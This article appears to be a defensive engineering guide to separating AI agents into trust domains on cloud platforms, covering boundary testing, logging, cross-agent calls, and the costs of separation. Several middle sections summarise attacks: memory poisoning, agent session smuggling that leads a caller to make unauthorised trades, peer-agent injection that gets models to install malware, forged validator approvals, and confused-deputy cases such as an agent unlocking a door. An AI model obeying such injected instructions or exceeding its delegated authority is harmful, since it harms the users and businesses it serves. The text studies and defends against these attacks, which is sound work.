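| Host | An administrator, or an agent that escapes its container, may reach everything on the machine | Use separate machines if either possibility is unacceptable |

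The pipeline is probably the easiest to miss, because it isn't an agent and people don't think of it as belonging to a group. It also has broad permissions. AWS says that anyone deploying agents with its command-line tool needs permission to create and delete resources, sometimes including roles. Suppose the retailer later adds a coding agent to the customer-service account and lets it change a code repository that all three groups use. An attacker who controls that agent could insert code that the pipeline then installs in the finance account. The access tests below would not reveal this problem, because the coding agent never has to call anything in the finance account. To find it, somebody has to trace who can change the pipeline or the code it installs, and which resources the pipeline can change.

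### Testing the boundary

The basic test is to send a harmless request from each group to every other group and confirm that it fails. AWS advises companies that serve several tenants to find every place where a request can reach a resource and check whether the request crosses a tenant boundary. For the retailer, a reasonable list of resources to test is container images, memory stores, code interpreters, agents and secrets.

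With $m$ groups and $r$ kinds of resource, there are $m(m-1)r$ cross-group requests that should fail. The retailer has three groups and five kinds of resource, which makes $3 \times 2 \times 5 = 30$. A request can also fail because the tester mistyped the name of the memory store, so each resource needs a control in which a permitted caller from the resource's own group makes the same request, which should succeed. The controls add $mr = 15$ requests, for a total of $m^2r = 45$.

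1. Create a test copy of each resource, such as a memory store with one invented record, a dummy secret and an agent that always returns the same reply.
2. Run the control request and confirm that it succeeds.
3. Send the same request from inside an agent's environment in each of the other groups, with the credentials that the agent's own code would use.
4. Confirm that the platform refuses the request because of permissions, and not because of some other error.
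5. Find the refusal in the logs.

A script should make these requests. If the tester instead asks the support agent to open the finance team's memory, the model may decline, and the tester won't learn whether the platform would have allowed it.

The test is also worth running with two roles. If the support agent's real role is narrow, AWS will deny its requests even if the finance account would allow them. To test the account boundary, the tester needs a temporary role with broad permissions, attached to a disposable agent and deleted afterwards. If AWS still denies this agent's requests to the finance account, the boundary works even when the caller's role is too broad.

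Mitigant's simulation automates something similar, but it puts both agents in the same account, where an attack using a wildcard role should succeed. A test of account separation would need to put the attacker and victim in different accounts.

Tests that try to write to memory should use a disposable store, because AgentCore can turn a stray test message into a lasting memory. The network needs its own tests, such as trying to connect to an address that isn't on the approved list. With Fleet, the tester can try to reach the finance cell's network address from the support cell, and check from the server that the support cell's token doesn't open the finance gateway.

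#### Finding the refusals in the logs

On AgentCore, the last step of the test may well fail the first time. Torkura found that by default CloudTrail records operations that manage resources, such as listing an account's memory stores, but not operations that use them. Reading another agent's memory, planting an instruction in it, running code in an interpreter and calling another agent left no entry until Mitigant turned on an extra logging category called data events.

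AWS's *Logging data events* confirms that data events are off by default and cost extra. AWS's security advice for AgentCore can easily give the opposite impression, because it lists calls to agents among the things CloudTrail records without mentioning the extra setting there. AWS notes in its instructions for AgentCore's gateway that CloudTrail's Event history page never shows data events, so a tester who has turned them on has to look wherever the company stores its logs.

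Even with data events on, the logs don't show the contents of each request. When Mitigant's attacking agent planted an instruction in the victim's memory, CloudTrail recorded the write but replaced the instruction with a placeholder. AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* describes the same redaction for its gateway and presents it as a security measure. The redaction is reasonable, since the contents could include customers' private messages, but an investigator who wants to know what an attacker wrote has to read the memory store itself or a separate record that the company keeps.

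Log entries from an attack are also hard to spot. In Mitigant's test, they were a small fraction of a log made up mostly of routine memory operations. Normal traffic between separated accounts should be rare, so a good first step is to set an alert on any refused request from another group. The tester should check that the alert reaches the team that owns the resource, because the finance team won't know about an entry that only the support team sees.

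#### Checking which identity an agent presents

A test can produce a wrong result if the agent runs under a different identity than the tester expects. This happened on Microsoft Foundry under the older design, in which Microsoft said a published agent would use its own identity instead of the project's shared one.

One user, bmis, in *[Bug] Published agents use project identity instead of distinct agent identity*, checked this by setting up a tool server that recorded the identity in each incoming request, and found that a published agent kept presenting the shared identity. Microsoft's directory did contain a separate identity for the agent, so anyone who checked only the directory would have thought the separation was working. The permissions an administrator had given to that identity had no effect, and the agent kept all the permissions of the shared one.

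The way bmis called the agent may explain the result. The sample code uses the project's general address, while in the older design a published agent also had its own address. If that is the explanation, the same agent could have two identities, depending on which address the caller used.

In *Foundry Agent App ID keeps changing*, Teixeira (May 2026) reported an even more confusing case. The same agent sometimes presented its own identity and sometimes the project's, so Teixeira had to keep changing a server's list of accepted agents. A Microsoft moderator replied that the changing identity was expected, because it depended on how the request ran, whether the agent used the older or newer design, and continuing changes to the platform.

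The moderator first suggested accepting both identities. That would stop the errors but also let in any other agent that presents the shared identity. If the retailer's payment server did this, an older support agent in the same project could call it too. The moderator's second suggestion, to recreate the agents under the newer design, would separate them much better. Putting the finance agent in its own project would also help, because the shared identity would then belong only to finance agents.

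To catch this kind of fault, the tester needs a server like bmis's that records who each request appears to come from. One request isn't enough if the identity varies. If the agent presents the wrong identity in a fraction $f$ of requests, independently each time, the probability that $k$ requests all miss the problem is

$$(1-f)^k.$$

If the fault affects 10% of requests, the tester needs to send 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. On Foundry the identity seems to depend on the route, so 29 identical requests could all fail to trigger it. It makes more sense to send several requests through each route that people and programs use.

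### When to test again

A platform update can open a boundary without anyone at the company changing a setting. Before OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, for example, an agent could by default see only its own sessions, including those with other users, and couldn't message other agents. The update reversed both defaults. If an operator had never touched these settings, perhaps because they were already safe, agents with session tools could read one another's conversations after the update. Explicit settings stayed in force, so it is safer to set a restriction explicitly even when it matches the default.

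The release notes warn about this near the top, but an operator whose servers update automatically might not read them. OpenClaw lets operators tie a Fleet cell to one exact copy of the software, so it changes only when somebody decides to update it. The operator can then run the tests on a new version before installing it.

Deleting an agent can also let all the remaining agents message each other. OpenClaw lets an operator list the agents that may message one another, but it treats an empty list as permission for everyone, and deleting an agent can empty the list.

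Moving an agent is another reason to test. Someone recreating an older Foundry agent in a hurry may give the new identity too many permissions or leave the old one with access that is no longer needed. Microsoft advises customers to remove unnecessary permissions at that point.

The retailer should therefore repeat the affected tests after any change to a platform version, role, organisation-wide policy, network rule or deployment pipeline, and whenever it adds, moves or deletes an agent. It should also run all 45 requests every quarter, alongside the role review that AWS recommends, to catch changes that nobody reported. AWS's *Appendix A* rates the risk of skipping simulated attacks between agents as high, and of skipping regular permission audits as medium. A script can send 45 requests in a few minutes, so a company that has already written one could run it every night.

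## Letting separated agents work together

Soon after the retailer moves customer service, finance and personnel into separate accounts, a customer reports that a $40 order never arrived. The support agent has the complaint, but only the finance account can issue the refund. Companies deploy agents together because the agents exchange work, so a company that separates them soon has to open a path between their accounts.

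A cross-domain call is a request from an agent in one trust domain to an agent or resource in another. Three groups have six possible one-way paths between them, and the retailer may need only one. Each added path can combine with others to form longer routes. Suppose customer service may ask finance for refunds, and finance may ask personnel about staff expenses. A stranger's text can then get from customer service to personnel in two steps if the finance agent passes it on, even though nobody has allowed customer service to contact personnel. If $a$ groups can already reach the caller, counting the caller's own, and the destination can reach $b$ groups, counting itself, one new path can connect up to $ab$ pairs of groups. A single path between two clusters of ten groups could therefore connect 100 pairs.

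### One call, step by step

Suppose the retailer takes the simplest approach and lets the support agent message the finance agent: "Please refund order 4417. The parcel never arrived."

#### Proving who is calling

The support agent's code signs the request with its role's credentials, using AWS's standard signing protocol. A valid signature shows that the sender had those credentials. An attacker who has taken over the support agent has them too, so a fraudulent refund request also arrives with a valid signature.

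#### Getting permission from both sides

Both accounts have to allow any call between them. A call to an AgentCore agent needs three policies: one on the caller's role, one on the receiving agent's runtime and one on its endpoint. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* illustrates this with two invented customers, or tenants, of a software company that runs a customer-service agent in its own account.

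Example Corp, a retailer, wants its developers and administrators to call the agent from its own account. The software company names the developer and administrator roles in the policies on the runtime and the endpoint, and Example Corp gives those roles matching permission in its own account. Without such policies, Example Corp's staff would typically have to assume a role in the software company's account. These policies grant narrower access, covering one action on one agent.

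AnyCompany, a healthcare business, uses the same agent for questions about patients' bills, and its compliance team insists that every call come from one private network. The software company writes one policy statement that allows AnyCompany's role to call the agent and another that denies the role whenever the request doesn't come from that network. The denial also covers requests over the public internet, which carry no network name. Because a denial overrides any permission, no other policy can accidentally let the role in from a developer's laptop.

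These policies are easy to damage during an update, because installing a new one replaces the old one. If an administrator adds a third tenant and forgets to copy Example Corp's statement, Example Corp's calls fail and somebody complains, but forgetting AnyCompany's denial lets AnyCompany's role call from anywhere without causing any failure. The runtime and endpoint policies also have to match. In AWS's sample, the first endpoint policy gives a different account number from the runtime policy, evidently by mistake.

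If an agent accepts OAuth tokens instead of signed requests, its policy can restrict callers by network, but not by account or organisation.

Both tenants in AWS's example share one agent, so the software company still has to match sessions to tenants. The arrangement controls where AnyCompany's requests start, which is narrower than AWS's claim that it keeps interactions that may involve health information inside a controlled network boundary. The software company's agent, in another account, still reads the requests.

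#### What the receiving agent does with the text

Once AWS accepts the call, the finance agent's model reads the message. The agent takes any further action under its own role. If it makes a payment, the payment function receives a request that carries the finance agent's credentials but doesn't show that a stranger's complaint prompted it.

#### What comes back

The support agent reads the finance agent's reply and might copy any bank details in it into a draft to the customer. The reply could also include instructions. Unit 42 describes an attack called agent session smuggling, in which a malicious remote agent inserts extra instructions into an open conversation, between the caller's request and the final answer. eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* reports two demonstrations. In one, the remote agent asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions until the caller leaked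 protected data, including its chat history. In the other, hidden instructions led the caller, a financial assistant, to make unauthorised stock trades. A user would probably have noticed nothing, because chat windows usually show only the user's request and the final response.

### The confused deputy

A fraudster can get paid through the refund call even when every access check works correctly. In 1988, Norm Hardy named this kind of failure the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

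*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a definition for agents. Let $R$ be the set of pairs $(s, t)$ in which $s$ may access resource $t$. An agent $a$ acting for user $u$ is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource $t$ for which

$$(u, t) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (a, t) \in R.$$

For example, an employee asks an agent to list everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the salary database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent runs the query, the employee has got around the database's permissions just by asking.

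When a weaker agent calls a stronger one, it takes the place of the user. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user wanted only a summary. The sub-agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service pays because it can check who is calling but not what the user allowed.

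*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. An agent therefore tends to treat a request from another agent as already approved.

The problem has turned up in Now Assist, an AI product from the workflow software company ServiceNow. Its agents can find one another and pass work along, and the product groups them into teams by default. AppOmni, a security company, found that an attacker could exploit this by planting text that gets agents to carry out unauthorised actions, even with protection features switched on. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker could copy data, change records and gain further privileges. AppOmni's Aaron Costello said that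 this "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings. AppOmni, which also sells monitoring for such agents, advises customers to separate agents' duties and supervise their actions. Separate containers would stop agents that don't need to work together from recruiting each other, but agents that have to exchange work would still need a way to communicate.

### Do models obey other agents too readily?

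The best-known evidence is from July 2025, and the models tested are now old. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models install malware on a test machine, using three ways to deliver the same malicious command. In the first, a user typed it to an agent that could run terminal commands. In the second, the researchers hid it as tiny white text in a document that the agent would look up. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which had the terminal.

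Seventeen of the 18 models ran the malware when the instruction came from a user, 15 when it came from a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Llama 4 resisted the instruction from both the user and the document, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted it only from the document.

The 100% figure is easy to misread. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts on each model, up to three times each, and called a model vulnerable if a single attempt succeeded. If a model gives in to each attempt with probability $p$, independently, the probability that it counts as vulnerable after 18 attempts is

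$$1 - (1-p)^{18}.$$

A model on which attacks worked only 20% of the time would count as vulnerable about 98% of the time. Results for individual prompts are more informative. The best peer-agent prompt worked on every model, while the best document prompt worked 78% of the time.

The researchers attribute the difference to models trusting other agents. That may be right, but other things changed too. The second agent's whole job was to carry out instructions from the first, and it received the command without the urgent, suspicious-looking text that had surrounded it in the document. A model might well obey a plain command from its usual source but refuse the same command in a hidden paragraph full of capital letters. Either explanation is bad for the retailer. The support agent might remove the signs of fraud that would have made the finance agent refuse.

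In a smaller test with three of the models, the researchers replaced the second agent's terminal with a tool that could only ping a network address. The agent took the address out of the message and ignored the malicious command attached to it, and the attack failed on all three models. The attack worked on all three again when the researchers used a file-search tool with an option for running other programs, so a narrow tool helps only if its options are narrow too.

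Newer models resist injected instructions much better, but they may still become less careful with a familiar partner. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often six models checked a partner's work over a series of games. With a partner that was always reliable, Claude Opus went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Two smaller models changed much less. Checking less makes sense with a partner that never fails, and an early failure made the models more careful again. But an attacker who took over a support agent after months of honest refund requests would inherit the same kind of record. The games didn't test that kind of attack.

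#### Adding a check outside the model

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a reviewing agent fails completely. Their pipeline had a supervisor that routed tasks, a researcher that gathered information, a validator that approved or rejected each task, and an executor that carried out approved tasks on a database of emails. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times under each main condition.

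In one attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a program that forged approvals. With no further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe task. The researchers then added two checks in front of the executor, one requiring a signed, single-use token tied to the task and the other comparing the proposed action with a written policy. Together, the checks stopped every unsafe task.

To see which check did the work, the researchers ran each one alone, against an attacker who had the signing key:

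| Check in front of the executor | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Written policy only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The token failed because the attacker could sign anything. Safin and colleagues write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". An attacker without the signing key would have had a much harder time, but the experiment didn't measure that.

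The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers derived the first policy from the same labels they used to grade the results. They got zero again with a separately written list of permitted actions, but the same group wrote both and there were only 60 tasks. The experiment shows that a correct policy can contain a completely compromised reviewer, but not how often a company would write a correct policy.

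In a second attack, the researcher agent picked up a document containing a forged approval. The validator was still working and approved no unsafe tasks, but the forgery made it overly cautious, and it rejected 49% of the safe ones. Adding another model call to remove claims of approval cut that share to 7%. The validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped them all. An outside check can therefore also make it safer to use a less cautious reviewer.

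Neither experiment put its agents in separate accounts, but both help show what an account boundary would do. In Lupinacci and colleagues' test, a boundary with no permitted path would have stopped the first agent from delivering its command. If a path had been permitted, the command would have gone through, but malware on the second machine would then have started with access to one account instead of two. Safin and colleagues' token is comparable to the signature on a cross-account call, because both show where a request came from and a hijacked agent can produce both. Once the retailer lets the support agent call the finance agent, it therefore needs a separate check on whether each refund is acceptable.

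### Following a request from agent to agent

One proposal is to track where a request came from as it moves between agents. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (January 2026), Ji, Wu and colleagues do this with mandatory access control, in which central rules, which the programs can't change, limit what each program may do. Their system, SEAgent, labels every agent, tool and document store. For example, an agent from an unverified source is labeled "unfiltered", and a tool that unlocks a door is labeled "high sensitivity". As the agents work, SEAgent records which agent or tool has passed information to which in a graph, and it checks the graph against its rules before each tool call. One rule blocks any call to a tool above low sensitivity if an unfiltered agent appears anywhere earlier on the path.

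Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a home assistant. A user installs a web-search agent whose hidden instructions tell it to ask for the front door to be unlocked before every search. The search agent can't operate the lock, but it sends the request to an agent that can, which unlocks the door. With SEAgent running, the graph shows a path from the search agent through the lock agent to the lock, so the rule blocks the call however the request is worded.

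SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39% to zero on AgentDojo, the set of simulated attacks that Muruaga also used, and stopped every attack on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. But these benchmarks test injected text reaching a single agent. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for the confused deputy problem and relied on the door example.

SEAgent's drawbacks look small, though the evidence has gaps. The rule checks took three to six milliseconds on average. In single-agent tests, SEAgent blocked only two legitimate tasks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled unfiltered. The multi-agent tests ran without the labels and rules because the tools were simulated, so they can't show how often the rules would interfere with agents that are supposed to cooperate.

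SEAgent's rules would immediately interfere with the retailer's refunds. Another rule stops unfiltered outside content from leading to a sensitive action, and every honest refund starts with a customer's message. If the support agent reads those messages from an inbox labelled unfiltered, SEAgent would block all refunds. The retailer could falsely relabel the inbox as trusted, or write an exception for refunds, which would need its own check on which refunds are acceptable. SEAgent would still be useful for blocking everything else, provided that one monitor could follow requests across all three accounts.

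### Trust in one direction

A path between two domains can be one-way. The per-user OpenClaw containers on AWS that Trilogy AI described belong to a service called Clawporate, and the description comes from the service's builder. Each user's gateway also has its own web address and access token, and one user's token doesn't open another's gateway. Traffic can enter a container only through a load balancer that checks logins. The builder says this leaves no way to move from one user's container to another's, but reports no attack tests.

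The builder also has a personal gateway with access to private files and a command line. The personal gateway can query the builder's work gateway on Clawporate and pass information to it, but the work gateway has no credentials for the personal one and no network route to it. The builder calls this "directional trust". OpenClaw has no built-in feature for it, so the builder has to choose carefully which credentials and network connections each gateway gets.

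Only the personal gateway can make calls, but it reads the work gateway's answers, so an attacker who took over the work gateway could use those answers to attack it. Unit 42's stock-trading demonstration attacked a caller this way. The builder says such an attacker couldn't move on to the personal gateway, which is probably true of direct connections. But the personal gateway has the private files and the command line, and it would need to treat each answer as untrusted.

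One-way trust is still worth having. The retailer could let the support agent write refund requests to a queue in the customer-service account, and have the finance account collect them. The customer-service account would then need no permission in the finance account, and a hijacked support agent couldn't start a conversation with the finance agent. The finance account would still have to check the requests it collected.

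### Designing a crossing

#### Open as few paths as possible

The safest option is to avoid connecting separated agents when the company doesn't need to. For instance, a weekly report could replace a live connection between two teams. Somebody has to maintain policies on both sides of every remaining connection. Because an agent may be able to follow one connection to another, the company should check what can be reached from the destination before opening a new one. It should also grant access to one named role, not to the whole customer-service account.

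#### Replace free text with a fixed form

A refund request needs only an order number, a reason chosen from a short list and a request number. A program can reject anything else, including a paragraph urging the finance agent to hurry. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs like this mainly because they prevent ordinary mistakes. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference, and the chatbot passes on the request in a sentence that omits the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request had been a form, the booking agent would have seen that the airport field was empty and asked.

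Every field in the form needs to be restricted. If somebody adds a "notes" box and the finance agent reads it, the stranger can write to the finance agent again. The reply needs to be restricted too. "Paid", "refused" and "sent to staff" are enough for the support agent to answer the customer, and none of them can carry bank details or instructions.

#### Let code decide

With a form like this, the retailer may not need the finance agent to handle refunds. An ordinary function in the finance account could look up the original payment, check that nobody has already refunded it, and return the money to the same card. Because the function doesn't use a model, a stranger couldn't persuade it to break these rules. The finance agent could go on handling invoices without accepting any calls from customer service.

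The function needs a rule about what it will do for the support agent. The obvious cure for a confused deputy is to allow only what the requester could do alone, but the support agent can't make payments, so that rule would block every refund. The finance team has to write down what it is willing to do on the support agent's behalf. If $G$ is that set of actions and $P_f$ is the set that the function's own role allows, the function should carry out only actions in

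$$G \cap P_f.$$

For example, $G$ might contain refunds of up to $100 each to the original card, at most 50 a day. Staff would handle anything larger. An attacker who controlled the support agent could still obtain refunds for parcels that had arrived. If somebody noticed within two days, the loss would be at most $100 \times 50 \times 2 = \$10{,}000$, and the money would go only to cards that had paid for real orders.

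Where the check runs also matters. Surapani and colleagues compare six possible places and find the same trade-off throughout. A check close to the model can take the agent's task into account, but the agent may be able to bypass it. A check at the resource is much harder to bypass, but often can identify only whose credential was used. The form partly solves this by sending the order number and reason to the resource, where the function can compare them with finance's own records.

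Reid and colleagues also advise checking permission again at every privileged action, because an approval can go out of date during a long task. A customer might cancel the complaint or receive the parcel after all. If the function accepts each request number only once, a repeated request can't trigger a second payment.

#### Don't pass on the caller's credentials

A developer in a hurry may let one agent hand its credentials to the next, since that makes permission errors disappear. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared this with issuing a new, narrower token at each step. If $C_k$ is the set of actions that the token at step $k$ allows, each new token must satisfy

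$$C_{k+1} \subseteq C_k.$$

Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 cases in which a sub-agent was hijacked. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the test environment with the original credential, but only 1.5 on average with a narrowed token. The size of this gap means little, because the researchers gave the original credential access to everything and could have made the environment as large as they liked. The more useful finding is that the number of actions available with a narrowed token depends on the task, not the size of the system. Checking a token took less than three millionths of a second. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

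They also found that the popular agent-building tools LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen put no limits on delegated permissions by default, so developers have to add them. Model Context Protocol tokens name the server they are for, which prevents someone from reusing a token on a different server, but the protocol doesn't narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another.

The refund function should therefore recognise the support agent by the agent's own identity, then pay under the function's own narrow role. This keeps payment credentials away from the support agent and the support agent's credentials out of the finance account. It also avoids a shared service account, which Reid and colleagues point out would hide who was responsible for an action.

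#### Test the open path too

The access tests from the previous section check that calls between groups fail. The refund path is now an exception, so the retailer also needs tests in which the permitted caller makes requests that it shouldn't. The tests could use the support agent's role to ask for $101, request a second refund for an order, reuse an old request number, and put a sentence where the order number belongs. The function should refuse to pay in all four cases.

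## What separation costs in money and labour

The retailer now runs its six agents in three accounts, with one path between them for refunds. Six accounts would keep the agents further apart, but each extra account needs its own network and upkeep, and agents that used to share records would need new paths to them. A rough monthly cost for any arrangement is

$$C = dF + nv + xb,$$

where $d$ is the number of trust domains (each in its own account), $n$ the number of agents and $x$ the number of permitted one-way crossings between domains.

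$F$ is the fixed cost of a domain, which the company pays even if its agents do nothing all month. It covers network gateways, security monitoring, logging, idle servers and staff time spent looking after the account. $v$ is the cost of running one agent for a month, mostly computing time and model calls. $b$ is the upkeep of one crossing, such as maintaining the policies on both sides and repeating the tests.

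Regrouping the same agents changes the number of domains, $d$, and the number of crossings, $x$, but hardly affects $nv$. A new domain that needs $\Delta x$ new crossings adds $F + b\,\Delta x$ to the monthly cost. The crossings can eventually cost more than the domains, because the number of possible one-way paths grows faster than the number of domains. Going from three domains to six raises the number of possible paths from 6 to 30.

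### What AWS charges

The prices below are AWS list prices for its US East regions in early December 2026, with a month counted as 730 hours.

An agent on a private network usually needs a NAT gateway to connect to the internet. According to AWS's *Amazon VPC*, a gateway costs $0.045 an hour in each availability zone (a separate group of data centres), even when nothing passes through it. Its public address costs another $0.005 an hour. Together they cost $36.50 a month in one zone, or $109.50 in three, which a company might use to keep its agents working if a zone fails. AWS also charges $0.045 for each gigabyte that passes through, regardless of the number of gateways.

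Security monitoring adds relatively little to the cost of separation because AWS charges by the volume of activity it analyses. *Amazon GuardDuty*, the price page for AWS's threat-detection service, lists $4 per million administrative events and $1 per gigabyte for the first 500 GB of network logs. Dividing the same activity among three accounts doesn't increase it, though each account adds some background activity of its own. New accounts get a 30-day free trial, so the first month's bill will understate the ongoing cost.

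Logging works in much the same way. In an example from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*, 200,000 agent calls a month produce 16 GB of records, which cost $6.50 to log.

Separation can cost far more when each domain keeps its own server running. AgentCore's default microVMs have no minimum fee, so an agent that nobody calls costs almost nothing. Under the Instances option, the customer pays for a whole server for as long as it runs, plus a management fee. The server in AWS's example costs $0.289 an hour plus a 12% fee, or about $236 a month if it runs continuously. With one such server per domain, three domains would cost $709 a month and six would cost $1,418.

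For the running cost $v$, AWS gives the example of a support agent that spends 90% of each ten-minute session waiting. Each session costs about $0.0067 in computing time, or $67 a month for 10,000 sessions. Model calls are extra and may well cost more, but their price doesn't depend on which of the company's accounts makes them.

### Six agents in one, three and six domains

The rest of the costing needs some assumptions:

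- Each agent handles 10,000 sessions like the one in AWS's example, on microVMs.
- Each domain has a gateway in one zone and $10 a month of background monitoring and logging.
- An hour of an engineer's time costs $100. Each domain takes three hours a month and each crossing takes two.

This gives $F = \$346.50$, $v = \$67$ and $b = \$200$. One domain has no crossings, and three domains have only the refund path. Six domains need at least four crossings: the refund path, a path from the forecast agent to the ledger, and one path each from the returns and delivery agents to the order records, which stay in the support agent's account.

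| Monthly cost | One domain | Three domains | Six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateways, monitoring and logging | $47 | $140 | $279 |
| Labour on the domains | $300 | $900 | $1,800 |
| Running the agents, without model calls | $402 | $402 | $402 |
| Upkeep of crossings | $0 | $200 | $800 |
| **Total** | **$749** | **$1,642** | **$3,281** |

Going from one domain to six adds about $233 to the AWS bill and $2,300 in labour. The split depends on invented hours, but gateway prices are so low that labour would cost more under most reasonable guesses. A company that looks only at its cloud bill will therefore greatly underestimate the cost of separation.

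If scripts cut the work on each domain from three hours to half an hour, six domains would cost $1,781, and crossings would become the largest expense. Crossings are harder to automate because somebody has to decide what each one should allow.

#### How low the fixed cost can go

Blank's *6,000 AWS accounts, three people, one platform* describes an extreme case: ProGlove, a maker of wearable barcode scanners, gives each customer its own AWS account. A team of three manages about 6,000 accounts containing roughly a million small programs. An idle account costs less than $1 a month, according to InfoQ's *AWS Details How One Customer Scaled to One Million Lambda Functions* (2026).

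ProGlove keeps the cost this low by mostly using services it pays for only when they run. A gateway at $36.50 a month in each of 6,000 accounts would cost $219,000 a month. Even the smallest server, which Blank prices at around $3 a month, would add about $18,000. ProGlove also removed unused message queues, which would hardly be worth the effort in a single account.

The $1 is a useful lower bound on the cloud part of $F$, but it leaves out the three salaries and the work of building the automation. ProGlove's accounts are also largely copies of one another, so one script can update them all. The retailer's finance and customer-service accounts contain different agents, tools and permissions. The retailer can reuse the basic setup, but somebody still has to understand each account. Even with ProGlove's similar accounts, InfoQ reports that the approach began to cause operational friction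 beyond 50 accounts.

### Sharing equipment between domains

AWS charges $0.05 an hour for each network attached to Transit Gateway, a service that connects networks. Domains could use it to save money by sharing one central gateway for outbound traffic, but the charge for each network is the same as the cost of a gateway and its address in one zone.

Suppose each domain needs gateways in $z$ zones. Separate gateways cost $0.05zd$ dollars an hour. A shared arrangement needs an attachment for each domain, another for the central network, and one set of gateways, which comes to $0.05(d + 1 + z)$. Ignoring charges for data, sharing is cheaper only when

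$$d > \frac{z+1}{z-1}.$$

Sharing never saves money with one zone. With three zones, it cuts the monthly cost from $328.50 to $255.50 for three domains and from $657 to $365 for six.

The saving has a price in security, because the domains now have a network in common. Whoever runs it has to set the routes so that the support agent's network can't reach the finance agent's. All traffic also leaves from the same few addresses, so a bank that accepts connections only from the finance team's address would accept them from the support agent too, unless it checked something else. Other items involve similar compromises:

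| Shared item | What the company saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private endpoints to cloud services | One endpoint per service instead of one per service in every domain | One bad change can cut off every domain |
| Logs and alerts | One place to search, and one definition of each alert | Anyone who can read the whole store sees every group's records |
| Deployment pipeline | One system to maintain | Whoever controls it can change every agent |
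| Always-on server | About $236 a month for each server avoided | The agents on it have to trust one another |

Central logging is usually worth having, and the retailer already sends its logs to a separate account. Blank also recommends it, but warns against bringing back the risks that the accounts were meant to isolate. The retailer could let each team read only its own logs and let only investigators read all of them. According to InfoQ, ProGlove lost some detail about individual customers when it centralised its logs.

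The shared server is a bad bargain for the retailer. It would save $236 a month, but it would put the support and finance agents back on one machine, which is much of what the company set out to avoid.

### Costs that don't appear on the bill

AWS sets quotas separately for each account, so separate accounts can't lend each other spare capacity. Let $u_g(t)$ be the number of sessions that group $g$ runs at time $t$. A shared account needs a quota that covers the busiest moment overall, while separate accounts each have to cover their own busiest moment:

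$$\max_t \sum_g u_g(t) \;\le\; \sum_g \max_t u_g(t).$$

If customer service peaks at 90 sessions at lunchtime and finance at 40 late in the evening, a shared quota of 100 might be enough for both. Separate accounts need quotas of 90 and 40, and somebody has to monitor both. A quota costs nothing, but an account that reaches its limit can't start new sessions.

Crowded accounts have the opposite problem. The software company Atlassian describes a busy production account that repeatedly hit its limits. Rate limits and retries slowed deployments, and reaching the resource limit blocked all deployments until AWS raised it. For the retailer, separate quotas seem worth some unused capacity because they prevent a flood of complaints from stopping the finance agent from paying invoices.

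Any setting the accounts share has to be updated in each of them. If an update succeeds in each account with probability $s$, independently, it succeeds in all $d$ accounts with probability $s^d$. When $s$ is 99.9%, that is 99.4% for six accounts but only about 0.2% for 6,000, so a company like ProGlove has to expect some failures in almost every rollout. Blank therefore advises deciding in advance how to retry or undo a partial rollout. With six accounts, failures are rare, so nobody may notice that the finance account missed a fix.

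Identical settings across accounts can also cause trouble even when every account works correctly. ProGlove's accounts once ran scheduled jobs at the same moment, which its engineers compared to attacking their own service. They fixed it by spreading out the start times and triggering some jobs by events instead of on a schedule.

Separation makes debugging easier within a domain but harder across domains. Blank says developers at ProGlove have less to think about because each running service belongs to exactly one customer. But if one of the retailer's refunds fails, the support agent's records are in one account and the refund function's are in another, and an engineer who can read the first may not have permission to read the second. The fault could be in the form, the network or a policy on either side. Recording the same request number in both accounts helps a lot, but only if it was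 set up before the failure.

Separation also keeps useful information from some agents. Suppose dozens of people tell customer service that one supplier's kettles catch fire. With a shared memory, the finance agent might find those complaints before paying the supplier's next invoice, but with separate memories it would pay without seeing them. Storing a second copy of the complaints in the finance agent's memory would be cheap, since AgentCore charges only $7.50 a month for 10,000 long-term records. However, it would again expose that agent to text written by strangers, which the separation was meant to prevent. A weekly count of complaints for each supplier would give the finance agent most of the useful information without the text.

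Finally, each account needs its own backups and a rehearsed way to restore them. Restoring one account can leave its records inconsistent with those in other accounts. For example, the refund function accepts each request number only once. If the finance account fails at noon and staff restore it from last night's backup, the record of requests accepted that morning is lost. If one of those requests arrived again, the function could pay it twice unless it also checked the card processor's records. But customer service can keep answering questions while the finance account is down, which it might not be able to do if one account held everything.

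### One set of agents per customer, or one for all

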